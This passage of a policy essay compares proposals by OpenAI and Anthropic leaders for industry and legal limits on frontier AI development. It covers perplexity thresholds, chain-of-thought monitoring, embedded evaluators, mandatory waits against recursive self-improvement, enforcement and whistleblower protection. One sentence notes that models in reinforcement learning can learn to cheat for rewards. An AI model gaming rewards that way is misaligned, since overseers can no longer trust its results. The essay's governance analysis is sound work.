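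OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers not cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. He worries that AI could find a series of large improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment wouldn't keep up. But he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026).

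A limit on computing power would be simpler than a limit on perplexity, but a better training method might produce the same model with a tenth of the computing power. A perplexity limit would still cover that model. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason.

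Pachocki admits four weaknesses. The first is that developers train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. They may also split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a file into 250 tokens and has an average error of 0.80 per token, while another divides it into 200 and averages 1.00. Both have a total error of 200, so they predict the file equally well, but the second looks worse. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring the error per byte instead. His company also published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's scores because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokens. He called that access a special case.

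A second weakness is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. A low score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* mentions Google DeepMind researchers who say it doesn't prove that a model is accurate either.

The third problem is the most serious for a limit on perplexity. Perplexity measures pretraining and misses most of what a model gains afterwards, such as the ability to reason step by step. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. It could also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where models can learn to cheat for rewards. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside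 perplexity but doesn't name them.

Finally, some text is impossible to predict, so even a perfect model would score above zero, and nobody knows how far above. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error if a perfect model would score 0.60, but only a fifth if it would score 0.30. Developers could therefore agree on a number without knowing how large a step it allows.

### Thresholds agreed among developers

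Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

They also want limits on how far AI surpasses people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. This goes beyond Pachocki's proposal, in which better monitoring is enough to justify the next step, but it is even harder to turn into a rule, because a model may be far better than people at mathematics and worse at running a shop. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)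 reports that Altman called it a high-level idea and said "the details will matter a lot".

Altman and Brockman want to relieve the pressure OpenAI faces when it makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They say that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. With common thresholds, a company would no longer lose ground by being careful.

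Publishing perplexity scores is a doubtful first step towards this, because rivals can learn from them how capable OpenAI's models are but not how careful the company is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, developers were safest when nobody knew anybody's capabilities. The scores would do more good if OpenAI also published what its monitors caught and missed, and which results had made it stop.

### Amodei's legal limits

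Amodei wants laws as well as agreements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he compared AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve before they can carry passengers. He proposed requiring outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block a model that failed.

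In September, Amodei also proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. They would examine training as well as finished models, and check whether a company was keeping its promises. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

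Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. Such evaluators are the most promising remedy developers have tried so far, because they could tell a rival whether a company is really waiting. But the banking precedent is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, or hope to work there one day, could make the same mistake.

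Amodei's November essay turned these ideas into five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test and audit models, and the authorities could stop the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
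- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve its successor. An agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could also stop a model that reached a given level of capability without the safety and security standards for that level.

The biggest change since June is that the government could act before a model goes on sale. Acting that early makes sense because many of the accidents of 2026 happened during training or tests.

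The compulsory wait would slow recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build a model, and each new model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The company would finish five models in about 234 days and, if nothing else slowed it down, could build any number more in the next 36 days. With a 60-day wait after each model, the first five would take about 474 days, and every later one would take at least 60 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

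The example exaggerates the effect, because a company could keep building with its previous model while it waited. A developer might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a big advance. Anthropic is trying the idea with its own 14-day wait, but that is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require.

### What happens to a defector?

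An agreement needs someone to notice when a developer breaks it, and something must then happen to that developer. The three proposals differ most on these points:

| Question | Pachocki | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Developers together | Developers together, with society deciding how far AI may surpass people | Congress, then an agency |
| Who verifies? | He doesn't say | They don't say | Embedded evaluators and official or licensed testers |
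| What happens to a defector? | He doesn't say | They don't say | The authorities can stop its model |
| What about foreign rivals? | He doesn't say | Countries keep competing while developers share standards | Chip export controls, protection against theft, and talks with China |

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that developers' voluntary commitments should become legal requirements enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, according to a summary by AInauten. His November proposal doesn't include such enforcement. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that nobody knows who would verify its milestone.

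Whether the gap matters depends on the game. In an assurance game, an agreement with good inspections could be enough, but in a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement also needs a penalty for racing. In the earlier example, racing was worth one point more than caution. Suppose racing carries a fine of two points, and inspectors catch 40% of the developers that race. The expected fine is only 0.8 points, so racing is still the better choice. If they catch 60%, the expected fine is 1.2 points, and caution becomes the better choice. The power to stop a model could work better than a fine, since a company that expects to own the most valuable technology in history may regard any fine as a business expense.

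None of the proposals could bind a developer in another country. Amodei wants to keep the American lead large enough for companies to slow down without losing it, by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing theft. He thinks American companies lead by six to 12 months at most, so a 90-day wait could use up between a quarter and a half of that lead if Chinese developers didn't wait too. He also wants talks with China, but it may not be keen to cooperate with a country that is withholding chips from it. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* accused him of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

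A treaty would also require much more inspection than an agreement among a few American companies. Jack Clark has described a research paper on what it would take to halt AI progress. He lists measures such as tracking chips from the factory, putting them in a small number of registered data centres, inspecting those centres and watching for new chip factories. Some of this would also help with pacing. But counting chips is not enough if an inspector has to tell whether a data centre is running a chatbot or using a new model to design the next one.

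### Why rivals find it hard to agree

Developers can already agree on some things. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared standard for grading the severity of jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). A company loses very little by grading jailbreaks the way its rivals do, far less than it could lose by accepting a limit on its next model.

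AI company leaders' public statements are encouraging. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought Amodei's September plan pointed in the right direction, though the details needed work. But according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A rival may conclude that Google isn't slowing down. Google could reply that it had tested the models properly, but outsiders couldn't tell who was right without evaluators inside the company.

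When OpenAI published its perplexity scores, Anthropic didn't immediately publish its own. This could reflect the distrust that Zarkesh described. Mowshowitz suggests it could instead be due to American securities law, which restricts what a company can say soon after selling shares. Anthropic's quiet period lasts until 14 December. If the company publishes its scores or proposes a better measure soon after that date, the law was probably the main obstacle. If it does neither, distrust becomes more plausible.

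Competition law is a more lasting problem. American law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a good motive isn't always a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. It is probably legal for developers to agree on how to measure perplexity, but an agreement not to train any model below 0.70 looks much more like a limit on output. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Congress could pass an exemption, or an agency could set the limit itself, so that developers would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other.

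Either way, they need a government that wants to help. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI, and Alberto quotes him as responding to the idea of a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". He did agree with the leading companies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. Do Rosario reports that the Democrats made sweeping gains in the November 2026 elections and that some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. The new Congress could pass a law, but if the president vetoed it, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

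Amodei thinks companies should set voluntary standards before laws are in place, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That is sensible, but voluntary standards put the most pressure on the companies that keep them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would accept a common limit. If one refused, the other developers would have to decide how far behind they were willing to fall.

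### Would shared rules protect incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would let the leading companies write the rules and then keep competitors out, since only the leading companies can afford enough lawyers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

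The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested limiting how fast the most capable AI improves each year and creating an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. They wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a high threshold from licences and audits. Amodei's five principles would likewise apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

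An exemption protects start-ups such as Argil that build products with existing models. It does less for a company that wants to challenge Anthropic or OpenAI, because that company would have to cross the threshold to compete. It would then need evaluators, testers and expensive security before its first frontier model had earned any money. A public fund could pay for new entrants' tests, but nothing similar would pay for their security.

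Some of the proposed rules would hurt the leaders most. If nobody may go below a log-perplexity of 0.70, a company at 0.72 soon has to stop, while one at 0.85 can keep improving until it catches up. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would also hold back the leaders while others catch up. These rules would make it easier to challenge the leaders, whereas expensive licences and audits would make it harder. The leaders would still have an advantage if they helped choose the limit.

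Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is harder to answer. A government that can stop a model could use that power to hurt a company it dislikes or help a friend. In June, Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and wanted the blocking power to cover only the four dangers on his list. He also suggested that the government could license several private testing organisations instead of doing all the testing itself. That would spread the power among more people, but developers might look for the most lenient tester.

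Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they followed the rules. Neither proposal looks like an attempt to get by with light regulation, since a company with that aim would more likely ask for a weak national law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits.

Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures to control superintelligence will make AI's ordinary problems, such as inequality, much worse. This is a good reason to prefer rules that would do little harm if the danger is exaggerated. Protected reporting and outside audits would be useful even then. A limit on training would be a damaging mistake in that case, though a government could lift it later.

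### Remedies inside a company

Even a perfect agreement between rivals wouldn't stop a manager from setting a bad deadline or ignoring a warning. Managers can relieve some of the pressure by reassigning staff. Brockman said OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. But the pause came after an incident, and permanent rules set beforehand would be more useful.

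Protecting employees who report dangers addresses the fear that keeps them quiet. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous channel for these reports and give the employee monthly updates on their response. The main gap is that the law protects only people whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A researcher who works on pretraining, as Coxon did, might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of illegal conduct, but building a dangerous model as fast as possible isn't necessarily illegal.

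Aviation provides some evidence that protection encourages people to speak up. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Pilots and other staff have filed a huge number of reports, and flying has become much safer since then. Better aircraft, instruments and training also contributed, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reports. Admitting a mistake also threatens a pilot's employer much less than trying to stop a billion-dollar training run threatens an AI company.

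The best way to protect against deadline pressure is to give someone the power to refuse the deadline. In September 2024, OpenAI said that a safety committee of its board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee can use that power only if it hears about the concerns, and the officials who decided to launch Challenger never heard the concerns about that launch. The company in the invented meeting could let its head of safety take four more weeks, and allow the chief executive to overrule her only in writing, with a copy to the board and the evaluators. The chief executive would then have to justify launching, instead of the head of safety having to justify waiting. This would work only if her pay and promotion didn't depend on the launch.

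The FAA let some Boeing employees certify parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf. A congressional committee that investigated the aircraft's two crashes found an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees in this role who responded, 39% reported possible undue pressure. They had formal authority, but they worked for a company that was in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Amodei's comparison with the FAA is a little less comforting than he suggests, because a regulator that lacks its own experts may delegate the work back to the company.

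Outside auditors can notice when standards slip gradually, because they aren't used to the company's way of doing things. State law has begun to require outside audits. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The first two mainly require developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027. The Illinois law adds an audit requirement. The audits will be most useful if the auditors can see internal records and don't depend on the developer for their next contract.

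Auditors also need a standard other than the developer's own safety framework, because a company that weakens its framework can still pass an audit against it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that companies in mature industries such as nuclear power perform regular, extensive risk assessments, while AI risk management might take decades of research to reach that stage. He recommends that developers adopt rough rules early and keep improving them. He also recommends that critics watch how often developers revise their rules and whether they settle the questions they left open. An auditor could check both and report every revision that weakened a rule.

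The nuclear industry's own inspectors have been useful, but they needed help from the government's regulator. For years, they criticised the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987, the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The industry's inspectors then put pressure on the company's board, and its top executives soon left. The company made serious changes only when it couldn't sell electricity from the plant.

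Reporting channels could also make agreements between companies easier to enforce, because employees could report a developer that cheats. Suppose 50 employees know about a secret training run, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will report it. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance rises to 92%. But colleagues don't decide independently, and all 50 may keep quiet if they believe that the rival is cheating too.
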